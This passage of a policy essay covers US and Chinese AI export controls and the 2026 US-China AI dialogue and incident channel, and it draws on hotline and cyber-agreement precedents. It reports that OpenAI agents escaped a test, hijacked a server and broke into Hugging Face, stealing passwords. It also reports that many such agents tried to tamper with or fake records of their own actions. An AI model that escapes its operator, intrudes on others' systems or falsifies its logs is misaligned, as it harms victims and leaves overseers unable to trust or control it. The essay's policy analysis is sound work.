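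Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but officials offered little public evidence against its account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but he didn't explain in the post what the danger had been.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day. A week later, The Straits Times reported that Mythos, which is meant for security professionals, was still open only to some "trusted" American organisations.

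The order can have done little to keep Claude from Chinese organisations, which already had no official access. It may have stopped some unofficial Chinese users for two and a half weeks. It also took Fable away from American defenders and allies. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry argues that the order treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to build their own AI. If Anthropic's account is right, Washington accepted these drawbacks to block an ability that foreigners could get from other models.

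### What Beijing decided

At about the same time, in the month to early July, China's Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss its own limits on foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, both hosted and open-weight. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Semafor noted in *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) that Washington was threatening to punish Chinese developers while Beijing considered keeping the same developers' models within China.

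On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), was open for comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. Exporters have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

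The table draws on *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), which reports the ministry's explanation, and on *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban on exports | AI that writes and varies malicious code, models trained on China's "core data", and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
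| Restriction | AI that helps find software flaws, and models above set levels of training computation, size or ability |
| Automatic licence or similar relief | Publishing AI technology as open source, and some uses on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad |
| Outside the controls | Using a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software), and technology that is already public |

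The limits for large models are 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable models. According to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The ministry's reasons resemble Anthropic's for holding back Mythos. The ministry said tools for generating malicious code could threaten critical infrastructure and, in the hands of non-state groups, could endanger people everywhere. It probably had commercial motives too. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the list would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

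So far, Beijing has chosen more oversight without closing off its models. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. There is firmer evidence from Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the world's strongest models, nearly three weeks after registration began. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also notes the exemption for access over the internet, which lets Chinese companies keep selling abroad. But if the ministries adopt the draft, they will have a licensing system they could tighten later.

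### When a restriction protects the country that imposes it

Withholding a model protects a country only while attackers can't get something equally good elsewhere, and that time helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws. Glasswing met both conditions for a few months, though maintainers repaired too little in the first weeks. Because the repairs also reached China, American spies may have lost some ways into Chinese networks. The June order gave defenders little or no time for repairs, since it took a tool for finding and fixing flaws away from the people who would have made the repairs.

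The Chinese draft could do similar damage if officials were slow to license tools for finding flaws, because Americans would lose some of the repairs that Chinese models make possible. Restricting these tools doesn't by itself prevent Chinese engineers from reporting the flaws they find. The greater danger to shared software is that they tell their own government about flaws and the maintainers never find out.

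Software made in China is the hardest case. If Mythos could find a flaw in a Chinese router but nobody uses the model to look for it, the flaw stays unpatched in Chinese homes and in any American homes with the same router. Criminals can take over routers in either country and use them to attack other targets.

Anthropic could run the search itself and send the result to the manufacturer without giving anyone in China the model. But under the 2021 rule the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry within 48 hours, and Chinese intelligence might learn of the flaw while American routers were still vulnerable. Anthropic could reduce that risk by sending a proposed repair with the report, since some Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write repairs. The manufacturer would still need time to test and release the repair, and the routers' owners would have to install it.

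## What the two governments have agreed and whether it can hold

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for official messages about AI. If a laboratory's model breaks into a network in the other country, the laboratory's government could use the channel to say that its army and spies were not involved. A company can report a flaw in a router by itself, but only a government can officially give that assurance. The channel is the most concrete result of three years of official contact on AI, but neither government has explained publicly how it will work.

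### From Geneva to Beijing

Fudan University traces the official talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Delegations then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though both sides called them constructive. No second round followed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall partly on who attended, and want senior officials to bring real technical experts next time.

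Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to a later agreement, so the talks may have been useful even though they seemed to produce nothing. The promise also required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons and neither accepted inspections.

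President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be about "AI protocols" and ranked them among the visit's three most important achievements. Neither statement specified what the officials would discuss. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found the same vagueness in the two governments' accounts of the whole summit, and called it "a mutually useful ambiguity".

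### The September texts

On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Beijing did not respond publicly at first, but within a week both governments had announced a channel.

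The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
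| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. The obvious difference is the name, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference is unlikely to matter much, since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Read literally, though, a channel for "SI incidents" could exclude something like the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved were not superintelligent.

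The lack of a definition of "incident" matters more. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Beijing's list of results also included a promise that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an accident involving a military AI system could concern both.

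### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but no known statement by either government contains the phrase. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no agreed safety mechanism. In September, Trump had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The report of "minimum guardrails" is therefore too weak to establish that the two governments reached an agreement.

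Bessent's claim has a better source. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A rule covering any military decision would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile on their own, while a rule covering only major actions would allow that, as well as drones that pick their own targets.

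The Chinese account, as EconoTimes describes it, supports only the general idea of keeping AI under human control. Bessent was close to the talks and may well have reported them correctly, but he gave one side's account in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer than the new understanding because both governments published it.

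The dialogue session due in November appears not to have taken place, or at least neither government seems to have announced one. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 23 November Brookings held an event on the progress of the dialogue and the channel, and its notice, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not mention a completed session.

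The silence is informative because the governments did publicise a similar meeting on trade. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November and that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week. Officials may have met on AI without announcing it. They could also claim that the presidents' conversation was the promised "exchange", since neither text defines the word.

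| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Reported by one side | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI | Complaints about the other side | One meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | | No public way to tell |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Future talks on AI | "AI protocols" (Bessent) | Preparatory talks in September |
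| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with a session around November, and an incident channel | The name "super intelligence" (White House) | No session or working channel announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General support for managing AI risks | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | Nothing announced |

### What the talks leave out

In his speech in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had already written that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi, by contrast, called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Both men can accept a channel between their two governments, since it creates no international body and doesn't limit what any laboratory builds. But this also means that no outside body can define an incident or settle a dispute about one.

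Chip controls are also excluded, as Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the Manhattan meeting, although Stanciuc describes them as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks, and the Commerce Department did so three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

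MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the dialogue. That is sensible for a channel meant to prevent accidents from causing a crisis, because a dispute over chips could otherwise delay it for years. But it also leaves Beijing with less to lose by walking away. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite the new export controls, which is a small sign that the dialogue can be kept separate from them.

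### If the models had been Chinese

Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that if the models that broke into Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the incident "would be an international crisis."

The timeline he quotes shows how easily investigators could have blamed the wrong people. The models attacked Hugging Face from a server they had taken over, which another company's customer had left open for testing code, rather than directly from OpenAI's computers. They encrypted their commands, stole passwords, and moved from one foothold into Hugging Face's internal network and source code, much as a professional spy would. Hugging Face did not learn whose models were responsible until five days after it disclosed the break-in.

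Suppose that during those five days American investigators had found a link to a laboratory in Beijing. They already knew that Chinese state hackers had used AI agents against American companies. Members of Congress would have demanded a response before anyone in the Chinese government had spoken to the laboratory. If the government had then said that a test had gone wrong, many Americans would have taken it for a cover story.

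Schneier gives no evidence for the word "crisis", and it may be too strong for a break-in at a private company. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of 21.5 million people from a government agency, and privately blamed China. Washington did not openly retaliate. If a Chinese model had accidentally broken into Hugging Face, sanctions and indictments would have been more likely than a crisis. The danger would be much greater if a model entered a power grid or a missile warning system.

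### How the incident channel would have to work

Bessent's test for when to send a message, whether there has been a national security event, is hard to apply early in an incident. In its first hours, the Hugging Face break-in looked like an ordinary crime against a private company. A rule based on facts the developer can check would be easier to apply. For example, a government could be required to send a message whenever an AI system has left its operator's control and reached a computer in the other country, however little damage it has done. Victims should also be able to start the exchange by asking whether an intruder belongs to the other side.

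The two governments would also have to agree on what to exclude. At the end of August a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster complained that Washington treats cheap Chinese models as safety threats, and asked for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept" (ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*). Beijing would reject a definition under which publishing a strong open-weight model was itself an incident. An article from Tsinghua University suggests borrowing three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions can produce specific events that can be reported when they happen. Systemic risks, such as widespread job losses, develop too slowly for an emergency line and belong in the dialogue.

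A government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on domestic rules that make laboratories report quickly. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not know at first that its models were responsible, so Washington could not have warned anyone in the first days. California's law on advanced AI, in effect since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the break-in was over in less than five.

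Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government has a single institution with both the technical skill to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy. In the United States, the Treasury negotiated the channel, CAISI tests models, and other agencies handle hacking. A Treasury official who answered a call might not understand the message, and a tester who did understand it could not promise that the military would wait.

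Each side would probably need an office that is staffed around the clock and allowed to send a short factual message without asking the leadership first. Political leaders could then decide how to respond. This would be a bigger change for Beijing, where officials tend to say nothing until the leadership has taken a position.

**What each side discloses.** The first message should help the victim stop the intruder. For that, the victim needs the addresses the intruder is using and the time it escaped, but not the model's weights or an account of how it got out. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. If OpenAI had described the flaw to a rival before repairing it, the rival could have used it to break in. A possible schedule looks like this:

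| When | What the sender discloses | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | An AI system has escaped, when it did so, which addresses it is using, and whether the operator can stop it | The name of the model and how it escaped |
| First days | What the system was meant to be doing, and which data it took | The test itself and the model's abilities |
| After repairs | How it escaped, and what the operator has changed | Details that would expose other systems |

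An unsupported claim that an incident was an accident is weak evidence. Suppose American officials face 100 break-ins linked to Chinese laboratories, of which 20 are accidents and 80 are attacks. Beijing claims that 18 of the accidents and 48 of the attacks were accidental. Only 18 of its 66 claims, or 27%, are then true, which is hardly more than the 20% the Americans would have assumed without any claim from Beijing.

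Suppose Beijing also describes the test the model was taking, and the description matches what the intruder took. In this invented example, Beijing could provide a matching description for 12 of the accidents, but could fake one convincingly for only two of the attacks. Of the 14 messages with matching evidence, 12 would be true, or 86%. The July break-in left this kind of evidence. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggest that they held material related to the test. Hugging Face could therefore have checked OpenAI's explanation against its own records.

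A government could send a false message in good faith if it relied on records that an AI agent had falsified. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents and that outside investigators found at least a fifth of them showed interest in tampering with records of their own actions. Some worked out how to fake the record of which tools they had used. A government sending such a message should therefore say which facts come from independent logs and which come from the model's own record.

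A government that received an honest report of an accident would have to do something in return, such as hold off retaliation for a few days while the two sides compared evidence. It would also have to decide whether to punish the company. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. A court convicted Robert Morris, the student who released it. A Chinese laboratory that expected Washington to indict its engineers after an honest report would have a strong reason to keep quiet, but full immunity would encourage carelessness. One compromise would be to make the laboratory pay for the damage and prosecute only those who hide an accident or cause harm deliberately.

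### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for such promises is an agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold regular talks between ministers, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

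Early evidence on compliance was mixed. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the agreement, with the first attempt a day after the announcement. But in June 2016 another security company, FireEye, reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen by about 90% in two years.

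The fall in hacking was real, but it began about a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused all of it. Other possible causes include the charges American prosecutors brought in May 2014 against five Chinese army officers for hacking companies, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, and Washington's threats of sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit. The agreement may have helped, but some of the hackers may have become harder to detect.

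The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that managed other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with China's civilian intelligence service. By then the two countries were also in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint. China denied breaking its promise.

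The 2015 agreement probably produced a year or two of partial restraint, which was worth having. A channel for reporting AI incidents would require less of both sides, because neither would have to give up something as profitable as stolen trade secrets. But in 2015 Washington backed its demands with a specific threat, and nobody has threatened a penalty for failing to report an AI accident.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

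The record of military communication in a crisis is worse. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats tried for hours to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. The two militaries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023 China refused to take the Pentagon's call about the suspected spy balloon. Its defence ministry later said it refused because Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

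That explanation suggests Beijing treats talks as something the other side must earn. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it restored them only after the two countries' leaders met in November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Washington has also called off meetings in anger, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the Chinese balloon in American airspace.

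Chinese strategists also have a more principled objection. They argue that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, when Washington should keep them away. They could similarly argue that a hotline for AI might let American laboratories take risks with powerful models and apologise afterwards.

Communication has worked when one side had something reassuring to say. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Washington used its hotline with Moscow to explain that the American aircraft rushing to the area were only going to investigate. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming.

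Both calls resemble the most useful message an AI channel could carry, a government's report of an accident on its own side before the other side discovers it. The official who receives such a report only has to listen, but one who is asked for an explanation may not know the facts or have permission to give them. The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 both followed events in which each side blamed the other. This suggests that the channel would work better for reporting one's own accidents than for accusing the other side, and that Washington should not count on a quick reply when it suspects a Chinese model of causing an incident.

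### Which promises anyone can check

| Promise | What the other side can observe | How well it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue | Whether the delegates turn up | Completely |
| Open a channel | Whether someone answers a test call | Well in quiet times, poorly for a crisis |
| Report accidents that cross the border | Intrusions into its own networks | Partly |
| Report accidents at home | Only leaks and public disclosures | Hardly at all |
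| Exchange testing practices | What the other side hands over, but not what it keeps back | Partly |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major attacks | Military orders and doctrine, if it can obtain them | Hardly at all |

Each government can partly check whether the other reports accidents that cross the border, because the victim may discover them itself. Suppose American defenders had a 50% chance of discovering each Chinese model that accidentally entered American networks, even without a report from Beijing. If Beijing hid three such accidents, the Americans would have an 87.5% chance of discovering at least one. They would still have to show that Chinese officials had known about it. They would probably not learn about an accident if the model never left China.

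Human control is much harder to check. A missile launched by software can look the same from outside as one launched on an officer's order, whether the officer considered the order carefully or approved it without reading it. A government could find out which had happened only through spying or after the event.

A promise can hold without inspections if each side would want to keep it whatever the other did. Neither Xi nor an American president has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war, so the 2024 promise is fairly safe for now. The pressure to break it would grow if one side came to believe that an attack could destroy its leaders before they gave an order. Bessent's broader promise about military decisions is less secure, because a faster weapon can win a battle, and officers are more tempted to leave a decision to the machine when they have less time to make it.

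The two governments could at least test whether the incident channel works. Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline every hour for decades. Regular tests of the AI channel, some unannounced and at night, would show whether the person on duty can read a technical message and find someone with authority. They wouldn't show whether Beijing would answer after a fight over Taiwan, or whether Washington would admit to an embarrassing accident.

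The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the leaders, through regular contact between the two countries' officials and armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). No such contact on AI is visible yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could name the offices responsible for the channel and set a date for a first test.
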